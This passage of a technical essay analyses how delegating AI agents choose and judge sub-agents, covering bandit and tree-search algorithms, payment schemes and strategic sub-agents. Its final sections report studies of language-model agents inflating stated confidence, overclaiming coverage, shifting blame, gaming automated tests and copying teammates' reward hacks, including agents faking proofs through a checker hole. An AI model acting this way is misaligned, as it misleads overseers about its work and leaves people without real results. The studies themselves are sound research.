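Sub-agents' errors can also mislead the orchestrator. Xu and colleagues looked at cases in which the BOAD team failed and a single agent succeeded, and found that the orchestrator had accepted a sub-agent's wrong output as fact. A check at that point could have prevented the failure as well as labelling it. In a serial chain of six agents that each succeed 90% of the time, 53% of tasks succeed. If a perfect check follows each agent and a failed agent gets one more independent attempt, each part succeeds 99% of the time and the chain 94%. False alarms reduce this benefit. If each check wrongly rejects good work 10% of the time and a rejection ends the task, even a chain of six perfect agents finishes only 53% of its tasks.

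BLADE comes closest to testing handover checks, although it applies them after the failure. For each step, it estimates which earlier messages the agent relied on and examines at most two of these handovers. It then classifies the agent as having used the information properly, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing one. In one record, a program correctly outputs Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. The error belongs to the agent that misread the output, although the wrong answer also appears in later messages.

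On three sets of records, selecting handovers in this way worked at least as well as checking all of them, with only 13% to 23% as many checks. But the checks were much better at finding inserted errors than natural ones. When BLADE reported a new error, it had found the decisive step in 59.5% of cases on the Pro runs from one team, compared with 11.9% on Who&When. Many of the other reported errors may be real mistakes that didn't decide the outcome, but a delegator that counted each one as a failure would be giving its agents mostly irrelevant labels.

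Whether checking saves money depends on the price and accuracy of the checks. Suppose a delegator wants to estimate the success rate of one agent in a chain of six. It can use only the final results, or it can pay to check all six agents on every task and need fewer tasks. The next table gives the highest price per check at which checking is cheaper, as a percentage of the cost of running the whole chain once. It assumes that the checks' errors are random and that the delegator knows their rate. It also assumes that a delegator using only the final results knows the other five agents' success rates, which favours that method.

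| Wrong labels | Agents succeed 90% of the time | 70% of the time | 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 116% | 275% | 1,033% |
| 10% | 35% | 158% | 655% |
| 20% | 6% | 77% | 361% |
| 30% | never cheaper | 24% | 151% |

In practice, checks use far less than most of these limits allow. The methods of Zhang and colleagues used between 17,000 and 149,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to judge a record, while the BOAD team used 1.13 million to work on one Live problem. The systems differ, but these figures suggest that judging a whole run uses between 1.5% and 13% as many tokens as the run itself. BLADE is cheaper still, at about $1.90 for all 1,228 failed runs. Accuracy is therefore the tighter limit. For six agents that each succeed 90% of the time, even free checks are less informative than the final result once more than about 23% of the labels are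 wrong.

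## Sub-agents that are still learning

When each delegator in the chain runs its own bandit algorithm, the arms improve while the delegators above are judging them. This makes them hard to judge even if every result comes back promptly with its task's identifier and all agents want the tasks to succeed. In the running example, b succeeds 65% of the time while it divides its tasks evenly between d and e, so it looks worse than c, which succeeds 70% of the time. Once b has learned to use e, it succeeds 90% of the time.

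This breaks the UCB1 proof, which assumes the best arm can look bad only through bad luck. Agent b looks bad because it really was worse when it did its first tasks, and those results stay in its average.

### The running example, solved

A delegator that stops exploring can stay with the worse sub-agent. If a gives b and c 100 tasks each, b divides its share evenly, and a then keeps whichever did better, a picks c about four times in five. From then on it loses 200 successes per 1,000 tasks.

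If a and b both run UCB1, there is hardly any problem. These estimates again assume that UCB1 keeps its indexes equal, and they ignore random variation. After 100 tasks, b has received about 63 and passed only ten or eleven of them to d, so its average success rate is already 82%. After 1,000 tasks, the loss is about 46 successes, compared with 43 if a could choose among d, e and f directly. The loss is this small because d and e differ so much that b quickly finds the better one, and because a initially explores so much that b gets about half the tasks anyway.

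The problem arises when b needs more tasks than a will send it. Suppose b cautiously divides its first 400 tasks evenly before settling on e. UCB1 then takes about 1,140 tasks in total to send b those 400. By then b's index is 0.84, which is no longer an upper bound on b's success rate because b is about to reach 90%.

If c succeeded 85% of the time, which is still worse than b at its best, a would go through about 29,000 tasks before it had sent b those 400, and would lose about 1,540 successes. If a had sent b its first 400 tasks, b would have finished learning with a loss of 100 successes.

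The reason for this jump is easy to derive. Suppose b has done m tasks and its average is lower than c's by δ. Agent a can pick b only if b's bonus covers the difference, so √(2 ln n/m) ≥ δ, which means

n ≥ exp(mδ²/2).

The minimum grows exponentially with m, the number of tasks b needs. For m = 400 and δ = 0.2, it is e⁸, or about 3,000. (The estimate is ten times higher because c has a bonus too.) If b needed 800 tasks, the minimum would be e¹⁶, or nearly nine million.

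This can also happen when b itself runs UCB1, if b has many sub-agents to choose from. Suppose b has twenty candidates, one that succeeds 90% of the time and nineteen that succeed 40% of the time, and c again succeeds 70% of the time. By the same estimate, a starts to prefer b only after about 19,000 tasks and has lost about 3,800 successes by then. A delegator choosing directly among all 21 executing agents would have lost about 730.

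Thompson sampling looked like the best default for late results, but it is riskier than UCB1 when sub-agents are still learning. It drops a poor-looking arm sooner, which is why its regret on stationary arms is lower. Once b has succeeded on 65% of 400 tasks, the chance that Thompson sampling draws a success rate above 85% for it is less than one in 10²⁰.

### A chain of UCB1 delegators is a tree search

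Game-playing programs face the same nested problem, since the value of a move depends on how well the program plays afterwards. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), proposed running UCB1 at every position in the tree of possible moves. They called the algorithm UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". A round of UCT goes as follows:

1. Start at the root of the tree and follow the branch with the highest UCB1 index.
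2. Do the same at each node until the path reaches a leaf.
3. Observe the leaf's reward.
4. At every node on the path, add this reward to the record of the branch taken there.

If the nodes are delegators, the leaves are executing agents and each round is a task, this describes a pass-through chain in which every delegator runs UCB1 on end-of-chain results. Unlike a node in a tree, however, a sub-agent may be reachable by several routes. Losses during learning also count in delegation because the rounds are real tasks, whereas a game program's rounds are simulations and a bad one wastes only computing time.

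Kocsis and Szepesvári first extended the UCB1 theorem to arms whose success rates drift but eventually settle. With UCB1's usual bonus, an inferior arm then receives at most

32 ln n/Δ² + 2N₀ + π²/3

tasks on average. The logarithmic term is four times that of UCB1. N₀ is the number of results after which an arm's bonus is always at least twice the error that learning further down still causes in its average.

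They then worked upward from the leaves. Executing agents are stationary, so the delegators directly above them have logarithmic regret. The average result of such a delegator is therefore off by about ln n/n. This error shrinks faster than the bonus, so N₀ is finite one level up. If the bonuses are multiplied by the depth, repeating the argument gives an error of order ln n/n at the root, or logarithmic regret over n tasks. However, the theorem does not give a value for N₀.

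### How long the initial period can last

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree in which N₀ is enormous. In the equivalent delegation chain of depth 20, agent 1 can give a task to a specialist who always scores 0.95 or pass it to agent 2. Agent 2 can give it to a specialist who scores 0.90 or pass it to agent 3. Each later specialist scores 0.05 less than the one before, until agent 20, who chooses between a specialist who scores 0 and one who scores 1. Nothing is random, and each delegator tries its own specialist before passing anything on.

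Until the score of 1 appears for the first time, every delegator sees that its own specialist beats anything that comes back from below by at least 0.05. In general, for depth D, the shortfall is at least 1/D. Let n_d be the number of tasks that have travelled d steps along the best path. The waiting rule from the running example, with δ = 1/D, gives

n_{d−1} ≥ exp(n_d/(2D²)).

Each level thus needs exponentially more tasks than the one below it, and Coquelin and Munos concluded that the total is given by D − 1 nested exponentials. But their recursion starts with two tasks at the bottom, and at depth 20 the formula turns these into exp(2/800), or about 1.003, so the number of tasks never starts to grow.

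Seventeen years later, Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired the proof. Passing a task on looks worse than using the specialist, so a delegator does it only when that option has the larger bonus, which means it has used it less. Each delegator must therefore have received at least twice as many tasks as it has passed on. This doubling carries the count upward until the exponential takes over. Combining the two rules gives these minimums:

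| Depth | Executing agents | Minimum number of tasks before the best agent gets one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 512 |
| 14 | 15 | about 34,500 |
| 15 | 16 | about 460 million |
| 16 | 17 | more than 10^7,537 |
| 20 | 21 | more than 10^(10¹⁴) |

At depth 20, fifteen doublings bring the count to 32,768. The next level up needs exp(32,768/800), or about 6 × 10¹⁷, tasks. The level above that needs about 10^(3 × 10¹⁴), and two more levels remain. Trying each of the 21 executing agents once would have been enough to find the best one.

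Coquelin and Munos also considered a larger bonus, √(√t/s), where t is the number of tasks the delegator has received and s the number it has given to the arm. The exponential in the recursion then becomes a square:

n_{d−1} ≥ n_d²/D⁴.

They calculated that even this version needs at least 10^156,837 rounds at depth 20. That figure is wrong. Repeated squaring puts 4 × (1 + 2 + 4 + …) in the exponent of D, but their derivation has 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + …), which is far smaller. The corrected bound of Orseau and Munos is

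2^(2^⌊D − 2 − 4 log₂ D⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down. At depth 20 this is only 2, and the doubling rule alone gives a better minimum of 524,288 tasks. At depth 30 the corrected bound is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. So the regret can still grow double-exponentially with depth, but from a later starting point. For the kind of bonus used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, their formula already gives 10⁷⁷ at depth 20 with a typical setting.

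This is a worst case, built so that every step towards the best agent looks like a mistake. The loss per task is also small, because agent 1 mostly uses a specialist that scores 0.95. After the initial period, regret grows only logarithmically. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Agent-UCT* for any finite tree whose leaves have fixed scores, and their proof is checked in the formal language Lean. They show that regret after T rounds is at most A ln(T + 1) + B, where A and B depend on the tree, and note that such constants can grow severely with depth.

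Current delegation chains are far too shallow to produce the tower of exponentials. Claude Code's default of three layers corresponds to the first row of the table. However, the running example had a 29,000-task wait with only two levels, so a shallow chain is safe only if its sub-agents learn quickly.

### Bonuses that grow with depth

An obvious repair is to give agents near the top larger bonuses, since they must allow for more learning below them. Coquelin and Munos multiply the usual confidence term for a node at depth d by

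1 + ((1 + √2)/√2) · ((1 + √2)^(D−d) − 1)

and add a smaller correction. In the running example, the factor is 1 for b's choice between d and e and 3.4 for a's choice between b and c. With these factors, the index really is an upper bound on what each sub-agent can eventually achieve, with a probability chosen in advance.

The regret is then of order (1 + √2)^D · √(n ln n). In the running example, with a 95% guarantee, after about 2,900 tasks the bound falls below the loss from always using d. For a binary tree of depth 20, the factor for a is about 32 million, and the bound becomes informative only after about 3 × 10¹⁷ tasks.

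To set the factors, each delegator needs to know the number of levels below it and the size of the whole tree. The method also cannot take advantage of an easy problem. In a deep tree, agent a would divide its tasks almost evenly between b and c for a very long time, even if every agent under b always succeeded and every agent under c always failed.

### Passing the best index upward

In the running example, agent a mistakenly judges b by the average of what d and e achieved, when b will eventually use only the better of the two. Flat UCB, also by Coquelin and Munos, computes an index for each executing agent from that agent's own results. Each delegator then takes the highest index among its sub-agents as its own and passes it to the agent above.

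Suppose b has given ten tasks each to d and e, with four and nine successes, and c has had 14 successes in 20 tasks. UCB1 at a compares 13 out of 20 with 14 out of 20 and picks c. Under Flat UCB, with UCB1's bonus for simplicity, the indexes are

- d: 0.40 + √(2 ln 40/10) = 1.26
- e: 0.90 + √(2 ln 40/10) = 1.76
- f: 0.70 + √(2 ln 40/20) = 1.31

so b passes up 1.76, c passes up 1.31, and the next task goes through b to e.

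The executing agents are stationary, so the ordinary proof applies to them, and it no longer matters how much the delegators have learned. With probability at least 1 − β, the regret never exceeds

6 · Σ (1/Δᵢ) · ln(2^(D+2)/(Δᵢ²β)),

however many tasks there are. The sum runs over the inferior executing agents. For the running example and β = 5%, this is about 355 lost successes, while the depth-based bonus has a bound of about 2,860 at 10,000 tasks.

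The bound on lost successes grows with the number of executing agents, which can be up to 2^D in a binary tree. With 1,024 agents and gaps of 0.1, the bound is nearly a million. Coquelin and Munos reduce this with another algorithm, BAST, for trees in which the leaves under one branch have similar values. If all of b's sub-agents were known to have success rates within 0.1 of each other, for instance because they run on the same model, a could cap b's index at b's average plus 0.1 and a confidence term. It could then drop a poor branch without testing every agent in it. But someone has to supply the 0.1, and in the running example the true figure is 0.5.

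Agent a doesn't need to know who d and e are, but it needs b to report its highest index, not just the outcome of each task. The report must also be truthful, and an agent that wants more work might exaggerate its index. Flat UCB also works only for pass-through chains, because in a serial chain the result depends on more than one agent.

### The polynomial bonus

In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found a gap in the original UCT proof. To use a logarithmic bonus at one level, Kocsis and Szepesvári needed the total of the results from the level below to have an exponentially small probability of deviating far from its expected value. The lemma they relied on requires a form of independence that does not hold in a tree.

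The gap may be impossible to close in that form. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the probability of large deviations in UCB's regret is only polynomially small, even on stationary arms. Intuitively, b may turn away from e after roughly ln n results, and the chance that all of those results are misleading is of order e^(−k ln n) = n^(−k) for some constant k, which is not exponentially small in n. The proof by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because their scores are fixed, but it does not cover a sub-agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

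The remedy is to replace the bonus √(2 ln t/s) with one of order t^(1/4)/s^(1/2). The two are about equal at 75 tasks, but the new one is 2.3 times as large at 10,000 tasks and six times as large at a million. Shah and colleagues prove that, with this bonus, if deviation probabilities fall polynomially at one level, they also do so at the next. Apart from any error in the values assigned to the leaves, the error of the root's average is of order n^(−1/2), so the regret is of order √n rather than ln n.

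For the cautious b with c at 85%, this bonus (with its constant set to 1) cuts the minimum wait from exp(mδ²/2) to m²δ⁴, so a sends b its 400 tasks within about 2,500 tasks instead of 29,000. But it later loses more successes by testing worse arms more often. UCB1 uses roughly 2 ln t/Δ² = 460 of the first 10,000 tasks to keep testing an arm that is worse by 0.2, which loses 92 successes. The polynomial bonus uses √t/Δ² = 2,500 tasks and loses 500 successes.

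This bonus is also the same, up to constants, as the larger one that Coquelin and Munos considered. The √n rate is consistent with the double-exponential wait because the rate hides a constant that depends on the depth and the gaps. The parameters must also be set separately for each level. One of them must exceed 2 at the top, 9 one level down, 37 at the next and 149 at the one after that. According to *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), calculating suitable constants requires an estimate of the smallest gap, which is one of the things a delegator is trying to find out.

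Shah and colleagues assume that a choice always leads to the same next node. Cömer and colleagues allow it to lead to one of several nodes at random, with fixed probabilities. This would cover a sub-agent that assigns tasks at random, but not if its probabilities change over time. *POLY-HOOT* (Mao, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a polynomial bonus for choices on a continuous scale, such as how large a budget to give a sub-agent. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extends this to random outcomes, with an error of order n^(−ζ) for some ζ below one half. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) proves the n^(−1/2) rate for a delegator that also tries to avoid very bad outcomes, but the constant grows exponentially with the delegator's risk aversion.

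The extension closest to delegation is by Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*. They let several routes lead to the same node, which then keeps a single record, as a sub-agent with several clients naturally would. The error is still of order n^(−1/2), provided that the routes have the same length. Their method also replaces the plain average that a node passes up with a power mean,

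(Σ (share of tasks given to i) · (average of i)^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. When b has divided its tasks evenly between d and e, it reports 0.65 for p = 1, 0.70 for p = 2 and 0.76 for p = 4. Only the value for p = 4 is higher than c's 0.70. The proof allows any fixed p. As with Flat UCB, b must report an estimate and not just results.

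The repairs compare as follows:

| Method | Regret as tasks increase | Possible regret as depth increases | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCT | Logarithmic after the initial period (proved for fixed scores) | Tower of exponentials | Each delegator's own results |
| Depth-based bonus | Order √(n ln n) | Order (1 + √2)^D | Levels below each delegator, size of the tree |
| Flat UCB | Constant, with high probability | Proportional to the number of executing agents | The highest index from each sub-agent, size of the tree |
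| Polynomial bonus | Order √n | Double exponential | Depth, an estimate of the smallest gap |

Flat UCB is the best of these for shallow pass-through chains with honest agents, because it has the strongest guarantee and requires only one extra number per sub-agent.

### Letting the lower levels learn first

The delegators could also take turns. If b finishes learning before a starts to judge it, a has stationary arms and the ordinary UCB1 theorem applies. The AMS algorithm, which predates UCT, works this way. It goes through the tree depth-first, completing a round of learning at one level before taking each sample at the level above.

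AMS converges quickly, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of levels, H. According to *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024), its error is of order H ln N/N, where N is the number of samples per node, and its running time is of order (KN)^H, where K is the number of choices per node. With two choices and 100 samples per node, (KN)^H is 40,000 for two levels and eight million for three.

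Delegators that remember what they have learned don't need most of this work. The cautious b needs its 400 tasks only once, which loses 100 successes. Agent a should then delete b's old record. Otherwise b would have to do another 1,600 tasks at 90% before its average reached 85%.

A larger network needs more training. With five candidates at each of four levels, there are 15 delegators below the first if the levels share their agents, and 155 if each delegator has its own. At 400 tasks each, training them takes 6,000 or 62,000 tasks respectively. The agents must also be trained from the bottom level up, so someone has to know the network's structure, send tasks to agents that look poor, and notice when each agent has finished learning. Training on tasks easier than the real ones could teach b the wrong preference.

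### Why UCT often works anyway

UCT does much better in practice than its worst case suggests. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman call it the algorithm of choice in most, if not all, recent successes of simulation-based planning, but argue that other methods suit online decisions better. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT, with a bonus adapted to the task, on random two-player game trees with two moves per position and depth D up to 20. The number of rounds it needed to find the right move grew roughly as 2^(D/2), the square root of the number of leaves.

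In a random tree, a branch with a very good leaf usually contains other good leaves, so even a crude average tends to favor that branch. The tree of Coquelin and Munos is an exception, because every average along the best path favors the wrong branch. UCT can also benefit when the deeper choices hardly matter. If all the agents below a certain level are equally good, the chain is effectively only as deep as that level. Sub-agents that run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions might come close to this.

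Some real problems are less favorable. In an abstract reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) report that UCT beats conventional search in Go but that conventional search still does better in chess. They attribute such differences to properties of the games' search spaces. In delegation, the property to look for is a very good executing agent whose delegator has mostly poor alternatives, as in the example where b has twenty candidates.

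Some evidence from language-model agents concerns designing a workflow rather than choosing sub-agents for live tasks. Li and colleagues used tree search to pick the steps of a workflow, with the finished workflow's score as the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain UCT reached a mean accuracy of 92.6% at the smallest budget, compared with 91.6% for AFlow, an existing method for designing workflows. A version that also accounted for the cost of each evaluation reached 93.1%. Each method was run only five times, so the differences may be due to chance.

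The logarithmic guarantee cannot explain results like these. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) notes that searches with language-model agents typically have a budget of tens to hundreds of evaluations, far fewer than UCT's convergence results require. At that scale UCB1 is still exploring widely. Even with c at 85% and b stuck at 65%, a would send b about 50 of its first 200 tasks. That would be enough for a fast-learning b, but the cautious b would still need 350 more.

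## Sub-agents with aims of their own

Even the cautious b eventually sends its tasks to e, because its aim is for them to succeed. A sub-agent run by another company may have a different aim, such as keeping its own costs down, and then more experience doesn't help. Suppose using d costs b 0.1 less than using e, in units where a success is worth 1 to a. If b only minimizes its costs, it always picks d, and a's best choice is c, which succeeds 70% of the time, although b could succeed 90% of the time by using e.

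Agent a can fix this by paying b slightly more than 0.1 for each task that goes to e. It then keeps about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per task, which is more than it gets from c. But a has to find out how much b needs and see whether b picked e.

### Payments in a tree of delegators

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers*, study such payments in a tree of any depth. In every round, each parent offers each of its children a recommended action and a payment, which the child gets only if it takes that action. The child may refuse and do as it likes. A player's reward depends on its own action and those of its children, and its earnings for the round are

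own reward + payment received − payments made.

Players further down affect these earnings only through the children's actions. Every player acts in every round, so the model is closer to a team in which everyone does part of the work than to a delegator that picks one sub-agent per task.

After each round, a player observes its own reward and its children's actions. With only end-of-chain feedback, player a couldn't tell whether b had accepted the offer. A failure wouldn't prove that b had ignored it, since e also fails 10% of the time.

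Scheid and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without payments, two players' combined reward falls short of the best possible by a fixed average amount per round, however many rounds they play. In the example, a gets 0.7 per task from c when 0.8 was available from b after covering its extra cost. Over 1,000 tasks, the lost value equals that of 100 successes.

### How a child's regret grows on the way up

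Payments bring a new problem. A child that is still learning sometimes refuses an offer it should accept, and this can cost the parent far more than it costs the child. Scheid and colleagues prove that if a child's regret over T rounds may be of order T^k, then whatever the parent does, there are games and children for which the parent's regret is at least of order

T^((k+1)/2).

Suppose T = 10,000 and the child's regret is at most √T = 100. The parent knows the smallest payment that makes its recommended action worthwhile, and adds a little extra. When the child refuses, it loses only the extra, but the parent loses about 1. If the extra is 0.1, the child can refuse 1,000 times before its regret reaches 100, and the parent loses 1,000. If the extra is smaller, the child can refuse even more often. A larger extra reduces the number of refusals, but the parent then overpays by more than 0.1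 in most of the 10,000 rounds and again loses about 1,000.

A regret of 1,000 is T^(3/4), so the same rule gives T^(7/8), or about 3,160, one level higher. In general, regret at level d, counting from the bottom, can grow like T^(1−1/2^d). These figures ignore constants and describe the worst case, in which the child refuses in exactly the rounds where it loses least by refusing. An ordinary learner would make some of its mistakes in rounds that matter less to the parent.

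### MAIL: wait, find the price, then learn

Scheid and colleagues limit this growth with an algorithm called MAIL, short for Multi-Agent Incentivized Learning. Each parent goes through three stages:

1. It waits until its children have learned to respond well to offers.
2. For each action of each child, it searches for the smallest sufficient payment by repeatedly halving the range in which that payment must lie.
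3. It adds a small margin to these payments, subtracts them from its rewards, and runs a bandit algorithm such as UCB on every combination of its own action and its children's actions.

In the example, a would offer b 0.5 for using e, then 0.25, then 0.125, all of which b accepts, and then 0.0625, which b refuses. It repeats each offer for many rounds, because a single refusal may be a mistake. The margin in the last stage means the child loses a lot by refusing, so it rarely does.

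If everyone uses MAIL, the regret of a player at level d is at most of order T^(1−1/(2d²)), up to logarithmic factors, and the players' combined reward per round approaches the best possible without any central coordinator. For T = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Level | Growth by the worst-case rule | MAIL's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
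| 2 | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| 3 | 3,160 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 9,310 | 9,100 |

MAIL's bound is the lower of the two only from level seven, where both are close to losing everything. What the theorem establishes is that the loss per round eventually goes to zero at every level. It also applies only if

ln T ≥ D² · ln(4BK ln T),

where D is the number of levels, B the number of children per parent and K the number of actions. For one parent with one child and two actions each, T must be at least about 700 million.

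The experiment is a toy game with 13 players on three levels. Every player above the bottom level has three children, each player has five actions, and the rewards are random draws between 0 and 1. Scheid and colleagues plot the cumulative regret alongside T^(1−1/(2d²)) to illustrate the theory. The experiment can't test the theorem, because the theorem's condition requires about 10³³ rounds for this tree. With the theorem's settings and T = 10,000, the top player's search for payments alone would take some 36,000 rounds.

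MAIL also relies on players not manipulating each other. During the search, b could refuse every offer below 0.19, even though 0.1 covers its costs. Agent a would then pay 0.19 per task and still prefer b, at 0.71, to c, at 0.70, so b would keep nearly all of the benefit.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) drops the requirement that the delegator see what the sub-agent does. The sub-agent privately chooses a language model and how many tokens to spend. The delegator offers a linear contract, in which pay rises in proportion to the measured outcome. In simulations on two sets of exam-style questions, MATH and MMLU-Pro, both sides converged towards the strategies the theory predicts. Those questions have known answers, and the paper leaves tasks without known answers to future work.

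### Sub-agents that keep part of the reward

A sub-agent can also accept a task and hold back part of what it could deliver, for instance by spending less computing time than the delegator paid for. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this as an arm that receives a private reward, passes some of it on and keeps the rest.

In their example, one arm always receives 1 per task and the other 0.8, and the delegator uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards. If the arms compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8 each time, gets almost all the tasks, and keeps about 0.2 per task. If neither passes on anything, the delegator splits the tasks about evenly, so the arms keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per task. Both arms earn more than when they compete, while over 1,000 tasks the delegator gets almost nothing instead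 of about 800.

The arms don't have to communicate to sustain this. Each watches how often the delegator picks the other. An arm that falls slightly behind passes on a tiny amount of reward to win back its share, and one that falls far behind punishes the other by passing on everything. Braverman and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low regret against adversarial rewards can be exploited this way. Regret doesn't measure the delegator's loss, because neither arm was passing on any reward that the delegator missed.

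This theorem doesn't cover UCB1 or Thompson sampling, which lack that adversarial guarantee, though UCB1 would still alternate between two arms that pass on nothing. The theorem also shows only that a bad equilibrium exists, and the arms might settle on a better one.

The delegator can fix this by committing to rules that work like a second-price auction. It asks each arm for its average reward, picks the arm that reports the highest, and keeps giving that arm tasks until it passes on anything other than the second-highest reported average. Each arm also gets some tasks at the end whose reward it may keep. The number of these tasks depends on the arm's initial report and is set so that an arm does best by reporting truthfully. In the example, the delegator gets 0.8 on nearly every task. Braverman and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best arm's average.

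This works only if the arms know their own averages and those averages don't change, which rules out sub-agents that are still learning. An arm must also make up any shortfall in a bad round itself, but a sub-agent that has just failed at a task can't hand over 0.8 of a success. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) therefore forbids arms to pass on more than they received in a round, and lets the delegator encourage honesty with a bonus at the end.

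### Claiming credit and shifting blame

A sub-agent can exaggerate even more easily. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten sub-agents with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95, three of which overstated their scores by 0.35 to 0.45. Choosing the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for using verified scores. Trusting the reports was worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 variations of the set-up. A test with real Claude models gave a result in the same direction, but it had only ten tasks, and verified scores did no better than random choice.

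The delegator in this simulation never learns from results. A bandit algorithm would soon detect that an agent claiming a 95% success rate succeeds half the time. Exaggeration does more damage to methods, such as Flat UCB, that rely on a sub-agent's own estimates.

Language-model agents respond to this incentive. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held each agent's answer and evidence fixed and asked it to state its confidence again. When high confidence would get the answer selected, agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, compared with a neutral request. Of the agents that could gain selection by exaggerating, 95.8% did. A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still did. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by 0.1 incurs a penalty of only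 0.01 times the penalty's weight, while selection brings the full reward.

If the delegator sees only the sub-agent's report, the result may also be just a claim. In 1,200 runs with six models, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use sub-agents with agents that were not allowed to. Those with sub-agents read more of the material, but incomplete reviews were still misleading about how much the agents had covered.

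A limited amount of such misreporting does limited harm. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, let each inferior arm alter its own results by a fixed total amount in order to get more tasks. If the arms can add B in total, the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling is at most of order

max(B, K ln T).

If one agent has a success rate of 0.7 and can fake ten successes, it can keep its average equal to a rival's 0.9 for 50 tasks, since 0.7 × 50 + 10 = 0.9 × 50. Using this agent instead of the rival for those tasks loses the delegator 50 × 0.2 = 10 successes, one for each fake. Against UCB, an agent does best by using all its fakes at the first opportunity.

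Shifting blame is more dangerous because it lowers another agent's record. The guarantee of Feng and colleagues requires that nobody can worsen the best arm's results. They cite earlier work in which an attacker who can do so makes UCB's regret linear with total manipulation only of order ln T. UCB rarely retries an arm with a bad record, so a few false failures can keep it from being chosen for a long time.

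Suppose two agents in a serial chain each succeed 80% of the time, and a judge blames whichever fails first. If the first agent writes its reports so that the second is blamed for half of the first agent's failures, the first appears to succeed 90% of the time. In every 100 tasks, the first agent escapes blame in 90, and 64 of those succeed, so the second agent appears to succeed only 71% of the time. An honest replacement for the first agent that succeeds 85% of the time would look worse than the agent it replaced.

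### Passing the check without doing the task

In the running example, suppose the final check is a set of automated tests, and d finds a way to pass them 95% of the time while doing only 40% of its tasks properly. Agent e passes only when it succeeds, which is 90% of the time. In the long run, b's UCB1 settles on d, and a sees b's pass rate approach 95%. Both delegators have logarithmic regret, measured in passed tests, but they get 500 fewer real successes per 1,000 tasks than if b had chosen e.

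The bandit rule selects for passing the check because it measures nothing else. If one of ten sub-agents has such a trick and passes most often, a delegator choosing at random gives it a tenth of the tasks, whereas UCB1 eventually gives it nearly all of them. Better exploration makes the delegator more likely to find this sub-agent. The guarantee of Feng and colleagues does not help either, because the allowance B grows in proportion to T when a trick works on every task.

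Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labeled "accepted" if the code had passed.

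Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These results for it come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team file, with a note that passing code is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
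| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats in the last row. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, but they also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because they saw in the file a method that worked. The cheating carried over to new problems within one conversation. With an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent continued from written notes alone.

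Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

Models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest work could never pass, so agents had more reason to cheat than on ordinary tasks. But cheats can also arise without being planted. According to the news site tbreak, Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, and one agent found a hole in the proof checker. Fake proofs of all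 the remaining problems followed within 27 minutes through a shared library, while other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints.

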